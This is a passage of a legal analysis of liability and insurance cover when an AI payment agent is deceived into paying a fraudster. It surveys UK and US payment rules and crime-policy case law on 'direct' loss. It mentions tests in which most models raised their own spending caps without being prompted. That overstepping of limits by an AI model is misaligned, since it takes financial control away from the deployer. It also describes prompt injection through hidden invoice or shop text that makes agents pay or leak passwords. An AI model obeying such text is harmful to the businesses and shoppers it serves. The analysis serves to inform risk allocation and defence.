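British authorities are still considering the problem. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether payments made by AI agents require changes to regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). In July the government consulted specifically on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. The government wants industry to lead on standards but is open to legislating, Pinsent Masons reports.

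### American consumers

Regulation E covers most electronic payments from personal bank accounts in the United States, though not traditional wire transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50, even if they were careless. The bank must prove that the transfer was authorised.

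An important exception applies when a consumer has given someone else access to their account. Transfers by that person count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Suppose a shopper gives an agent her bank login and a fake shop deceives it into paying. The bank could argue that she made the payment using the agent as a tool, or that the company running the agent made it with access she had provided, and either argument would leave her with the loss.

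Her best response is that the fraudster initiated the transfer by using hidden instructions to operate her agent remotely. That reading is plausible, but it is easier to accept if the agent followed a direct command than if it merely relied on a false price or name.

The result changes if the fake shop persuades the agent to reveal the shopper's password and the fraudster then logs in and initiates the transfer. Regulation E's official commentary treats access obtained by fraud as unauthorised, so the shopper can lose $50 instead of the full amount.

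Banks cannot avoid these rules by contract, because federal law voids any term that waives a consumer's rights under them. A term making customers liable for their agents' mistakes therefore cannot apply to an unauthorised transfer. But a bank does not need such a term if the law already treats the agent's payment as the customer's own. RUSI reports that in October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned customers about "rogue agents" and urged them to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls consumers' legal protections "murky".

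### American businesses and the security procedure

The distributor's own claim falls under Article 4A, which makes authority less important than it is for consumers. A payment order binds the distributor if the distributor authorised it or if agency law makes the distributor responsible for it. But even an unauthorised order can bind the distributor if three conditions hold:

- The distributor and the bank had agreed on a security procedure, such as a code or a digital key, for checking that orders are genuine.
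- The procedure was commercially reasonable, judged partly by the size and pattern of the customer's usual payments and by what similar customers use.
- The bank proves that it followed the procedure, acted in good faith and complied with any written restriction the customer had placed on payments.

The deceived agent had genuine credentials and would have passed most such procedures. The distributor could therefore lose even if it persuaded a court that the agent had no authority to pay an impostor. It could still argue that the procedure was too weak for $480,000 payments or that the bank ignored a written restriction. A list of permitted accounts therefore protects the distributor much more if the bank has it on file than if it is only in the agent's instructions.

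Under Article 4A, the bank bears the loss again if the customer proves that the order was not caused, even indirectly, by anyone whom the customer had entrusted with payments, or by anyone who had gained access to the customer's transmitting equipment or obtained security information from a source the customer controlled. The distributor could argue that its agent is not a "person" and that the fraudster only sent an email. The bank would answer that the fraudster gained access to the payment system through the agent. The bank's answer seems stronger, because the drafters wanted to protect customers from leaks on the bank's side, and this failure began on the distributor's side.

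### What a bank's software knows

The distributor might instead bring a claim against the receiving bank, because the name on the payment order did not match the fraudster's account. The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) makes that claim very difficult.

Studco, a metal fabricator in New York state, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018 it received emails in Olympic's name giving new bank details. Studco did not check them and made four payments totalling $558,868.71. The account was at a credit union and belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for a property business. The credit union's software recorded that the name on the payments did not match the name on the account. But it produced hundreds to thousands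 of such warnings a day, many about something as small as a missing initial, and nobody read them.

The trial judge held the credit union liable because reasonable routines would have revealed the mismatch, but the Fourth Circuit reversed. Under Article 4A, a receiving bank may rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number identify different people. The court held that an individual must actually know this, so a warning that nobody had read did not count. It saw good reason for Studco to bear the loss, because Studco had dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number.

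Judge Wynn agreed that an individual's knowledge was required, but thought there was some evidence of it. Before the last two deposits, worth more than $150,000, a compliance manager had begun investigating Taylor's account because of her attempted overseas transfers. Wynn still ruled for the credit union because he concluded that Studco had to seek a refund from its own bank, JPMorgan Chase. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025) to Supreme Court review, 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union added that its software generated each warning only after accepting the deposit.

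The decision has an odd consequence when both sides use AI. If the credit union had assigned an AI agent to read the warnings, and the agent had flagged Taylor's account, the credit union would apparently still have known nothing until an employee read the flag. Yet the distributor's software can bind the distributor. The difference arises because the rule is meant to let banks process huge numbers of payments by account number without human review. That made sense when checking a warning required a clerk. The justification is weaker if software can distinguish a missing initial from a completely different name at little cost, but changing the rule would probably require legislation.

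The distributor should check its account agreement before giving up on recovering the money from its own bank. If the payment order named the real supplier but gave the fraudster's account number, Article 4A can excuse the distributor from paying for the order unless the bank proves that the distributor had notice that banks may pay by number alone. Account agreements commonly include that notice, but if the distributor never received it, it could recover the $420,000.

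### Purchases by card

American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but use by anyone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised, and a shopper may well have given an agent that authority by supplying the card. Even if the payment was authorised, the shopper can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. This usually resolves a loss to a fake shop, whether a person or an agent placed the order.

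Card networks have begun to provide for AI agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists Visa's Agentic Ready programme, which launched in March 2026 with Britain and Europe in its first phase. It also lists American Express's ACE, which launched in April with what the association calls the first network-level protection for agents' purchases. This protection is contractual, so it depends on the terms and on whether the purchase used the network's approved method. It would not cover the distributor, which paid by bank transfer.

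The table assumes that the agent had permission to make payments and that the customer reported the loss promptly.

| Payment | Likely answer | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| UK bank transfer by a consumer or very small business | Probably authorised, with a good but untested claim for reimbursement | Whether deceiving the agent counts as deceiving "a consumer" |
| UK bank transfer by a larger business | Probably no refund | Whether the agreed consent covered accounts not already on file |
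| US consumer's bank transfer, sent by the agent | Probably no refund | Whether the consumer gave the agent access, and whether the fraudster can be said to have initiated the transfer |
| US consumer's bank transfer, sent by a fraudster who took the password from the agent | Refund of all but $50 | Who logged in and sent the order |
| US business bank transfer | No refund in most cases | Whether the bank followed a reasonable security procedure and any written restrictions |
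| US business's claim against the recipient's bank | Fails in most cases | Whether an employee knew that the name and number did not match |
| US consumer's credit card purchase from a fake shop | Refund likely | Whether the goods arrived |

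## Testing whether the loss resulted directly from the fraud

If its bank owes it nothing, the distributor will turn to its insurer. Many businesses hold a crime policy, which covers theft and certain kinds of fraud. These policies usually cover computer fraud only if the loss resulted directly from it, and American courts have disagreed for a decade about what "directly" means when fraudsters deceive an employee. Suppose for now that a clerk, not an AI agent, paid the distributor's $480,000 invoice. The fraudster used a computer to send the invoice, but the money moved only because the clerk decided to pay.

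A lot of money can depend on the word. Insurers often sell separate cover for social engineering fraud with a much lower limit. In one of the cases below, the policy paid up to $1 million for computer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering fraud. With those limits, and ignoring any deductible, the distributor would recover its whole $420,000 under the computer fraud cover and $100,000 under the social engineering cover.

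### Direct as proximate cause

Courts that equate "directly" with proximate cause ask what the fraudster could foresee. Under that test, the clerk's payment does not break the link between fraud and loss, because a fraudster who asks for money can almost certainly foresee that someone will send it.

Medidata, a software company, lost about $4.8 million in 2014 after fraudsters posing as a senior executive emailed its employees. Code in the emails made the company's mail system display the executive as the sender. The fraudsters told employees to send money for an acquisition, and the employees did so the same day. The company's policy covered losses from the fraudulent "entry of Data into" a computer system or a "change to Data elements" in it.

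In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, upheld an award to Medidata of $5.84 million, including interest. It held that the disguising code was both an entry of data and a change to data, although nobody had hacked the company. It noted that New York courts generally equate direct loss with proximate cause. Employees had to act before any money moved, but they believed they were obeying a superior, and the court did not think their actions were enough to break the causal link between the fraud and the loss.

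The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, explained its reasoning in much more detail a year later. At 9:10 one morning in July 2015, the controller of a staffing company called Principle Solutions received an email that appeared to come from a managing director. It told her to wire money for a secret acquisition and to deal only with a lawyer named Mark Leach. "Leach" then sent her details of an account in China. The company's bank, Wells Fargo, held the payment and asked her to verify it. She asked "Leach", who told her that the director had approved it, and she relayed this to the bank. Wells Fargo released the money at 11:21, and Principle lost $1.717 million.

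Principle's policy covered loss "resulting directly from a fraudulent instruction" that directed a bank to pay money from its account. The insurer, Ironshore, argued that "directly" meant "immediately", and that Leach's messages and the bank's hold had come between the instruction and the loss. In *Principle Solutions Group, LLC v. Ironshore Indemnity, Inc.*, Judge William Pryor (2019) wrote that "directly" in this phrase describes a kind of causation and means proximate cause, though he accepted that dictionaries also define it as "immediately". Under Georgia law, an intervening act breaks the chain of causation only if the original wrongdoer could not reasonably have foreseen it. The fraudsters had foreseen attempts at verification and prepared for them by telling the controller to speak only to their accomplice. The controller's own mistake was also foreseeable, because a fraudulent instruction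 "necessarily contemplates that an unwitting employee will negligently transfer money".

Judge Tjoflat dissented. He agreed that "directly" meant proximate cause but thought a jury should decide whether the email had proximately caused the loss. He accepted that the email had led naturally to the controller's approval of the payment. But Wells Fargo then held the payment and warned her about fraudsters who pose as executives, advising her to verify such requests with the person who had supposedly made them. She could have done so by telephoning the director. In Tjoflat's view, her response to the bank released the money, not the original email. He added that the majority's test would always provide cover, however many warnings the company ignored, which left "directly" with no meaning.

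That last criticism goes a little too far. If the real director had told the controller that the email was false and she had paid anyway, her decision to pay would probably have broken the chain of causation under Pryor's test, because fraudsters do not expect people to pay once they know the truth. But Tjoflat was right that such cases will be rare.

### Direct as an unbroken sequence

A policyholder can also win without persuading a court to adopt proximate cause. American Tooling Center, a Michigan manufacturer, owed money to a Chinese supplier. In March 2015 someone impersonating the supplier's employee emailed new bank details. The manufacturer's treasurer checked that the supplier had finished the relevant stage of work, chose which invoices to pay and typed in the new account number. A colleague then approved each wire. The company had no procedure for verifying a change of bank account.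 By the time the real supplier demanded payment, the company had sent the impostor about $834,000.

The manufacturer's policy with Travelers covered "direct loss" that was "directly caused by" computer fraud, defined as using any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer of money. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the manufacturer in 2018 and said the manufacturer would have won even if "direct" meant "immediate". The court grouped the events into two steps: the fraudulent email, and everything the employees did because of it, up to the transfer. The transfer was the "point of no return" because the company then lost control of the money.

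The court took the phrase "point of no return" from a case about prepaid debit cards, in which the policyholder still controlled its money after the first transfer and the insurer won. Under the same approach, the first transfer would not have been the point of no return if the distributor's clerk had moved the money into an account that the distributor could freeze and a fraudster had emptied it a week later.

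Travelers also argued that paying the impostor was not a direct loss, because the manufacturer owed that money anyway. It said the loss came later, when the manufacturer agreed to pay at least half of the debt again, this time to the real supplier. The court compared this to a thief who snatches a five-dollar bill as its owner is about to repay a friend. The thief directly causes the loss even though the owner owed the money. The distributor also owed its supplier, so it could expect the same argument from its insurer and could respond with the court's reasoning.

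The Ninth Circuit followed this approach in a case from California. In March 2019 an accounts clerk at Ernst & Haas, a property management company, received emails that appeared to come from its founder. She paid two invoices, for $50,000 and $150,000. A third, for $470,000, made her suspicious, and she emailed the real founder, but the first two payments had already gone through. The company's insurance policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer", but the insurer, Hiscox, refused to pay because an employee had initiated the wires.

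The trial judge dismissed the company's case, reasoning that the clerk had authorised the payments. In *Ernst & Haas Management Co. v. Hiscox, Inc.*, Judge VanDyke (2022) found this circular, because it meant the fraud "became 'authorized' precisely when it succeeded". Initiating a transfer, he wrote, is not the same as authorising a payment. The clerk had acted on the fraudulent instruction, so there was no intervening event and the company lost its money immediately.

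VanDyke distinguished an earlier case, *Pestmaster*, in which a company had authorised a payroll contractor to withdraw money to pay its taxes, and the contractor kept some of it. In that case, the transfers were genuine and the theft came afterwards. The distinction matters to the distributor because its bank may be entitled to treat a deceived clerk's payment as authorised, while under *Ernst & Haas* its insurer may not.

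The ruling came before any trial, so the court assumed the company's account of the facts was true. The court also did not decide whether the policy sold in 2012 still applied. Hiscox relied on a later version, and the company argued that this version had reduced its cover without proper notice.

### Direct as immediate

Other courts have looked for a closer link and treated the employee's decision to pay as a separate event. The best-known case involved Apache, a large oil company. According to *Fifth Circuit Rules That Computer Fraud Provision Does Not Encompass Fraudulently-Induced Wire Transfer Claims* (2016), in Insurance Law Alert, a caller claiming to represent Petrofac, one of Apache's suppliers, asked Apache to send future payments to a new account. The Apache employee refused without a formal request on Petrofac's letterhead, so the fraudsters emailed one from an address that resembled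 Petrofac's. An employee checked it by calling the number on the letter, and Apache began paying Petrofac's genuine invoices into the fraudsters' account. Law360 reported that the scam involved $7 million, of which $1.5 million was in dispute with the insurer.

Apache's policy used the same phrase as the Ernst & Haas policy, but the Fifth Circuit (2016) ruled for the insurer. It attributed Apache's loss to fraud, carried out partly by email, together with Apache's own flawed investigation. Robins Kaplan's *Phishing Scam Is Not Covered Computer Fraud Under Commercial Crime Policy* quotes the central passage, in which the court called the email "but one step in Apache's multi-step, but flawed, process" for paying large invoices. According to Tugander's *Circuit Says*, the court also thought that Apache would never have changed the account details if it had investigated more thoroughly.

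The court treated Apache's poor check as part of what caused the loss, which is surprising because the policy did not require Apache to be careful. The insurer did have more favorable facts than most, since the fraud started with a telephone call and the email mattered mainly because Apache had asked for a letter.

*Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance Co.* (9th Cir. 2017) supports the narrow reading only indirectly, although it is often cited alongside *Apache*. Taylor & Lieberman was an accounting firm that managed money for clients. A fraudster took over a client's email account and asked the firm to wire money abroad, and an employee made two payments of just under $100,000 each. The trial judge held that the firm had suffered no direct loss because the money belonged to its client. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result for a different reason. The policy required an unauthorised entry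 into the firm's computer system, or instructions that spread through it like malicious code, and an ordinary email was neither. Because the appeals court decided the case on what counts as the fraud, it did not need to decide how close the fraud must be to the loss.

SJ Computers, a Minnesota company, had a better argument that someone had misused its computers. A fraudster got into the purchasing manager's email account and used it to send false invoices to the chief executive, who paid them, and the company lost about $600,000. Lanterman (2022) reports that its policy with Travelers had a $1 million limit for computer fraud and a $100,000 limit for social engineering fraud, which the policy defined as intentionally misleading an employee by posing as, among others, a supplier. The company first claimed under the social engineering cover and then tried to claim under the computer fraud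 cover.

Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in August 2022. Healthcare Perspectives' *A Cautionary Tale* (2022) quotes his remark that SJ Computers had not lost "a penny" when the fraudster hit "send" on the emails. The company had tried to treat the fraudster's use of the manager's account as a separate event that caused the loss. Schiltz replied that if the court were to split the scheme into separate events, the one that directly caused the loss was the chief executive's decision to act on the invoices. *Minnesota Federal Court Rejects Insured's Attempt to Cast Social Engineering Fraud As Computer Fraud*, by the law firm White and Williams, adds that he interpreted "direct" in the context of the whole policy. That context was unusually helpful to Travelers because the policy had a section written specifically for this kind of fraud.

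### Counting links and hours

In March 2025, a court in Illinois avoided choosing between these readings by comparing the length of the chain of events in each case. The Office of the Special Deputy Receiver manages the affairs of failed insurance companies. In June 2021, a fraudster tricked its chief financial officer into entering his email password on a false login page. According to the Office's *Brief and Required Short Appendix* (2025), the fraudster changed the officer's inbox rules to divert incoming messages, then used the account to order eight wires to banks in Asia. The Office sent $6,849,228 and recovered $2,870,500, so it lost just under $4 million.

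One of its insurers, HSB Specialty, accepted the claim under its social engineering cover, which had a sublimit (a lower cap for one kind of loss) of $250,000. HSB refused to pay under its computer fraud cover, which applied to loss "as a direct result of" an unauthorised input or modification of data. It argued that the employees' conduct had caused the loss, and cited rulings from other states.

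Insurance Law Alert's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses Arising Out Of Cyber-Crime* (2025) explains why the judge refused to dismiss the claim. She found fewer "links" and less time between the hacking and the loss than in the cases HSB cited, which also involved different policy wording. She held that the computer crime did not have to be the only cause, and that the decisions requiring a stricter link concerned fidelity bonds, which protect businesses against dishonest employees, rather than ordinary insurance policies. She added that the Office could meet even the stricter standard. Sending an email involves an input of data, so each fraudulent email could itself be a computer crime, and each wire was "a direct response to those emails".

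The last of these reasons is much more useful than the count of links, because the number of links depends on who is counting. The insurer in *Principle Solutions* identified two intervening causes in a fraud that took a little over two hours, and the dissent listed eleven steps. The Sixth Circuit reduced several weeks of work at American Tooling to two steps. Elapsed time is a weak guide to causation, though it is easier to measure. A clerk who receives a false invoice on Monday and pays it in the company's usual Friday run decides no more independently than one who pays within the hour. A long gap matters mainly because it leaves time for other events, such as a warning or a second investigation.

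The ruling has also had little chance to influence other courts. The judge decided only that the claim could go ahead, and in July 2025 the court dismissed the claims against HSB with prejudice, so the Office cannot bring them again. The Office's brief gives no reason for the dismissal. The Office had also sued a second insurer, Hartford, and appealed after losing. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Receiver Loses Bid to Revive Phishing Coverage Dispute* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit ruled for Hartford on June 18, 2026. But Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered Under Policy* shows that the court relied on an exclusion for emailed instructions, so the appeal did not test the reasoning about "direct" loss.

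In its brief to the Seventh Circuit, the Office based its argument about "direct" on *First State Bank of Monticello* (2009), in which the same court had refused to import proximate cause from tort law into a dispute over a bank's bond. Insurers usually welcome that refusal, but the court held that it also prevented the insurer from using the related idea of an intervening cause. The loss was still direct even though the bank's officers had broken its own policy, because the bank would not have lost its money without the fraud. Rejecting proximate cause can therefore leave a policyholder with an easier test.

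### The best argument on each side

Insurers can fairly say that computer fraud cover is one product among several. Almost every business uses computers for almost every payment, so if an email anywhere in a scheme is enough to trigger the cover, it becomes insurance against fraud in general. The Fifth Circuit gave this as a reason for its decision in *Apache*. An insurer that set its premium for the risk of hacking would be paying for a different risk, that any employee might be deceived.

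They also object to borrowing from negligence law. When Travelers (2018) asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider *American Tooling*, it complained of confusion over whether a tort standard of proximate cause now applied to its crime policy, and if so to which parts. Negligence law determines who ought to pay for a harm, whereas a policy is a contract in which the parties have already agreed what the insurer will pay for. If the parties wrote "directly", the word should exclude some losses that a fraudster caused.

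Policyholders answer that the narrow reading would exclude far more than that. Their policies cover fraud, which works by getting someone to do something. If the victim's act always breaks the chain of causation, the policy won't apply whenever a fraud succeeds in deceiving an employee, as VanDyke pointed out. It would still cover theft by a hacker who moved the money without anyone's help, but an insurer that wants to cover only hacking can write that in the policy. The Sixth Circuit made the same point about Travelers, and courts generally interpret unclear wording against the insurer that drafted it.

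The narrow reading also weakens the incentive to verify payments. Apache demanded a letter and telephoned to check it, and those steps became part of the chain of events that defeated its claim. American Tooling, which had no procedure for checking, won. The courts and facts differed, but an insurer that relies on intervening events will generally find more of them at a company that tries to verify its payments. Companies still have a good reason to verify, since a check that works prevents the loss.

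The policyholder's argument seems stronger when computer fraud cover is the only cover in the policy that could apply, because the narrow reading then leaves an ordinary email fraud uncovered. It seems weaker when the company also bought social engineering cover at a lower limit, because paying such a claim under the larger limit would make the smaller one almost pointless. Even then, an insurer can fail to win at the first stage, as HSB did.

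### How far wording and state law explain the split

State law governs insurance contracts, and no two of these policies were quite the same. The table shows what each policy required the loss to result from.

| Case | State law | Event that had to cause the loss | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apache* (2016) | Texas | Use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer | Insurer |
| *Taylor & Lieberman* (2017) | California | Unauthorised entry into a computer system, or self-spreading instructions | Insurer |
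| *Medidata* (2018) | New York | Fraudulent entry of data, or a change to data, in a computer system | Policyholder |
| *American Tooling* (2018) | Michigan | Use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer | Policyholder |
| *Principle Solutions* (2019) | Georgia | Fraudulent instruction directing a bank to pay | Policyholder |
| *Ernst & Haas* (2022) | California | Use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer | Policyholder, before trial |
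| *SJ Computers* (2022) | Minnesota | Fraudulent entry or change of data directly into a computer system | Insurer |
| *Special Deputy Receiver v. HSB* (2025) | Illinois | Unauthorised input or modification of data | Policyholder, before trial |

Differences in policy wording explain some of the results well. Travelers insured both American Tooling and SJ Computers, and both companies sent money to a fraudster because of deceptive emails. American Tooling's policy required only the use of "any computer", while SJ Computers' policy required someone to enter or change data "directly into" a computer system and had separate cover for deceived employees. Given these differences, a judge could easily agree with both decisions.

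*Apache* and *Ernst & Haas* both interpreted the same phrase, so wording cannot explain their different outcomes. State law does not obviously explain them either. The Fifth Circuit applied Texas law but relied heavily on decisions from elsewhere, and the Ninth Circuit applied California law but took its reasoning from a case under Michigan law. Indiana's highest court has also interpreted the phrase. Its 2021 ruling in *G&G Oil*, cited in the Special Deputy Receiver's brief, held that a ransom paid to a hacker resulted directly enough from the use of a computer, even though the company had chosen to pay.

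Georgia provides the clearest evidence that state law is only part of the explanation. Buechner (2018) reports that in the debit card case, decided in May 2018, the Eleventh Circuit held that under Georgia law a direct result follows "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption". Nineteen months later, in *Principle Solutions*, the same court, also applying Georgia law, held that "directly" means proximate cause. Pryor's opinion does not discuss the earlier decision, which was unpublished and so did not bind later judges.

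The split is less even than it looks because some of the opinions are unpublished. The appeals courts issued *American Tooling*, *Principle Solutions* and *Ernst & Haas* as binding precedents, and policyholders won all three. *Apache* and *Taylor & Lieberman*, which insurers won, are unpublished, as is *Medidata*, which the policyholder won. The insurer in *Apache* asked the Fifth Circuit to publish its opinion, and the court refused. Insurers can still cite *Apache* and *Taylor & Lieberman* for their reasoning, and a judge outside the Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits may find it more persuasive than the reasoning in the published opinions. Even a published federal opinion does not bind state courts, because a federal court applying state law is often only predicting what the state's highest court would decide.

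### Placing a new case

Someone with a new loss can take the questions in this order. The later ones depend on answers to the earlier ones.

1. **Find the policy that applied and copy out its causal phrase.** Note what the loss must result from, since a use of "any computer" is far easier to prove than an entry into the company's own system. Check whether the insurer changed the wording at a renewal and gave proper notice.
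2. **Identify the fraudulent event that fits those words.** It may not be the first event in the story. In the HSB case the hacking of the account came first, but each later email could also count, and the emails were closer to the payments.
3. **Find the point of no return.** This is when the policyholder lost control of the money, which may be later than the first transfer. In the distributor's case it is probably when the bank carried out the order, and the later recall of $60,000 reduces the loss without changing when it happened.
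4. **List everything that happened in between, with times.** For each event, record whether the fraudster asked for it, whether it was part of the company's normal routine, or whether it had some other origin. A clerk's approval of a false invoice belongs in the chain that the fraudster set off. The same clerk's decision to add an extra zero does not.
5. **Look for a real chance to stop.** A bank's hold, a colleague's doubt or a failed telephone check is the insurer's best evidence of an intervening cause. Record whether the fraudster anticipated it, as in *Principle Solutions*, or whether someone learned the truth and paid anyway.
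6. **See whether another part of the policy describes the fraud better.** If it does, compare the limits, and expect the insurer to argue that the more specific cover is the only one.
7. **Apply the stricter reading of "directly" before the looser one.** If every event between the fraud and the point of no return was a response to the fraud, the policyholder can argue, as American Tooling did, that it wins on either reading. If it needs proximate cause to win, the governing state's law becomes decisive, and a ruling from that state's highest court counts for more than any federal decision in the table.

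## Deciding whether the agent's own act breaks the chain

In each of these insurance cases, a person read a message, believed it and sent the money. In the running example, the distributor's AI agent, not a person, read the invoice and requested the $480,000 payment, which the bank could have sent within a minute. How this affects the insurance claim depends on whether a court sees the agent as the fraudster's tool or as an intervening cause of the loss.

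### The argument that software shortens the chain

The distributor would do well to start with the rulings that policyholders lost, because those rulings relied heavily on human decisions. In *SJ Computers*, Chief Judge Schiltz said that the chief executive's decision to act on the false invoices caused the loss. In *Apache*, the Fifth Circuit pointed to employees who had investigated the request badly. The distributor can say that no employee decided anything after the invoice arrived, and that the software turned the fraudster's input into a payment, much as an old vending machine dispenses a chocolate bar for a metal slug.

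Criminal law has long used similar reasoning about people. If a man gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine and she unwittingly kills a patient with it, he has committed murder. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent. Software seems even more clearly an instrument, because it has no will of its own.

Whose tool the agent was matters to authority, but causation depends on what prompted the agent to act. An insurer could object that the agent was the distributor's instrument, not the fraudster's. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant "a tool, not a person" when it attributed the assistant's visits to the user. But the same objection would have defeated the policyholder in *Ernst & Haas*, whose clerk worked for the company. The court still found no intervening event, because she was acting on the fraudster's instruction.

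The agent's speed also helps the distributor. If the agent pays within a minute, the loss easily meets a requirement that it follow immediately. There is also no time for a colleague to raise doubts or for the bank to call, which are the intervening events an insurer would otherwise look for.

### The argument that the agent intervenes

The insurer would answer that an AI agent is much less like a vending machine than the distributor suggests, because it can compare an invoice with the supplier's file, ask for confirmation or refuse to pay. In the tests of Circle's wallet, half the models never paid the attacker, and another paid only once. An insurer could argue that software that usually refuses has made a decision when it pays.

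This argument does little to hurt policyholders in courts that already side with them. Those courts never denied that employees make decisions. The Sixth Circuit kept the employees' acts within the chain because the fraudulent email had induced them, and that reasoning applies equally well to software. In *Principle Solutions*, the Eleventh Circuit asked what the fraudsters could foresee. Someone who hides text in an invoice for software to read plainly intends the software to act on it, and so can foresee that it will. An unpredictable response doesn't show that the software acted independently, because a fraudster who repeats an attack that works one time in twenty still causes the loss when it succeeds.

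The insurer would have a stronger argument in a court that follows *Apache*, partly because agents leave better records than clerks. Many models produce written reasoning before they act. The distributor's log might include a passage noting that the account number differed from the one on file, but that the invoice explained the change. A clerk would probably have thought the same thing without writing it down. The insurer could present the passage as evidence of a flawed investigation like Apache's, although a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted.

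The insurer could also blame the distributor's decision to let software spend up to $500,000 unsupervised. That decision is a but-for cause of the loss, but it came before the fraudster's invoice, and an intervening act has to come after it. The Illinois judge in the HSB case also held that the computer crime did not have to be the only cause of the loss.

The insurer's argument from delegation is stronger if it relies on *Pestmaster*, the case of the dishonest payroll contractor. But that contractor stole the money after a legitimate transfer, whereas the distributor's agent sent the money straight to the thief.

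The insurer's position is much stronger if the agent did something that the fraud had not prompted. In the variant where the agent raised a $100,000 limit to pay the invoice, the change was part of the fraud if the hidden text included an instruction to make it. If the agent raised the limit unprompted, a strict court could well find an intervening act. Under a foreseeability test, the distributor could still argue that the fraud caused the loss, because a fraudster who sends a large bill expects the recipient to find a way to pay it. Most models in the Circle tests raised their own caps even without an attacker.

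### A fraud on an automated phone system

The closest precedent is the Eleventh Circuit's *Interactive Communications International, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Co.* (2018), in which the fraudsters dealt only with computers. Interactive Communications, known as InComm, sold vouchers, called chits, in shops. A buyer phoned InComm and entered a debit card number and the PIN on the chit. Computers answered the calls and credited the chit's value to the card.

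The fraudsters found that they could redeem a chit repeatedly by making two calls at once. One call loaded the money onto the card while the other returned the chit to its unredeemed state. Between November 2013 and May 2014, they redeemed 1,988 chits 25,553 times, or about 13 times each. InComm lost $11.4 million. The case concerned the $10.7 million of this that the fraudsters had loaded onto cards issued by a bank called Bancorp.

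InComm's policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The trial judge ruled that the callers had used telephones, not computers. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed because the callers had used their telephones to manipulate InComm's computers, whether or not they knew a computer was answering. King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Delivers Partial Victory for Policyholders* points out that the ruling helps other companies with public-facing phone systems. It should also help companies that deploy AI agents, since a fraudster who emails an invoice to an agent uses the computer that processes it.

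InComm lost on the word "directly". After consulting dictionaries, the court took the strict view that the loss must follow the fraud at once, with nothing coming in between. It then divided the events into four steps:

1. The fraudster redeemed a chit a second time, which gave the card more purchasing power. None of InComm's money had moved yet.
2. InComm transferred the same amount to an account at Bancorp. Its contract allowed 15 days, but it usually did this within 24 hours.
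3. The cardholder bought something from a merchant.
4. Bancorp paid the merchant from the account.

InComm said it lost its money at step 2. The court put the loss at step 4, because InComm could still stop the money until then. InComm had once blocked cards holding $1.9 million from duplicate redemptions, and did not tell Bancorp for nearly a month. That money was still in the account when the court ruled. Payment to the merchant was therefore the "point of no return". That payment could come weeks or even years after the telephone calls, and only after InComm, the cardholder and Bancorp had each done something more.

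The fraudsters got the cards credited without lying to any employee, so no deceived clerk's decision could break the chain. The claim still failed, because the court objected to what happened after the machine had responded. InComm sent money to Bancorp believing the redemptions were genuine, but the court treated this as just another step.

The distributor can rely on how the court divided the events. The court treated the computers' actions (accepting the PIN, crediting the card and resetting the chit) as part of the fraud at step 1. If a court treated an AI agent's handling of an invoice the same way, very little would separate the fraud from the distributor's loss. The insurer would reply that InComm's system followed fixed rules, whereas an agent selects among possible actions. It could add that one dictionary definition the court quoted requires the absence of any "intervening agency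 or influence", and that this need not be human. The opinion doesn't settle the issue, because nobody had reason to argue that the phone system exercised judgement.

InComm might have done better with a different account of when its loss occurred. The Eleventh Circuit noted that a cardholder could spend the money almost immediately, before InComm had sent anything to Bancorp. It did not consider whether such losses were direct, because InComm had always insisted that each loss occurred when it transferred the funds. The court also noted in a footnote that some dictionaries define proximate cause as a cause that acts directly, which suggests that the gap between the two readings of "directly" may be smaller than it looks. The opinion is weaker authority now that the same court has adopted proximate cause in *Principle Solutions*.

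### Which agent payments resemble it

A loss from an agent's payment resembles InComm's loss if the deployer can still stop the money after the agent has acted. The table applies this test to some common tasks.

| What the deceived agent does | When the deployer loses control of the money | Resemblance to InComm's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a bank transfer to the fraudster | When the bank carries out the order | Slight |
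| Sends cryptocurrency to the fraudster's wallet | When the network confirms the transfer | Slight |
| Changes a supplier's bank details before a monthly payment run | When the bank carries out the payment run | Considerable |
| Issues a refund as store credit | When someone spends the credit | Close |
| Moves money to a prepaid account that the deployer can freeze | When the account provider pays someone else | Close |

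The distributor's transfer belongs in the first row, although an insurer might say the $60,000 recall shows that the distributor still had some control over the money. InComm could block its cards without anyone's permission, whereas a recall depends on the receiving bank finding the money and returning it.

The monthly payment run is the hardest case in the table. The agent acts on the false bank details at once, but the money leaves weeks later through a routine process that an employee could have stopped. The Sixth Circuit would probably group the payment run with everything else that followed from the fraud, as it did in *American Tooling*. Under the reasoning in *Interactive Communications*, the delay and the later payment could defeat the claim.

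### Whether anyone can deceive a machine

Even if the loss was direct, the insurer might argue that there was no fraud because nobody was deceived. Deceiving someone ordinarily means making them believe something false, and it is doubtful that software believes anything. Courts faced this problem long before AI agents, when people began to cheat vending machines and cash machines.

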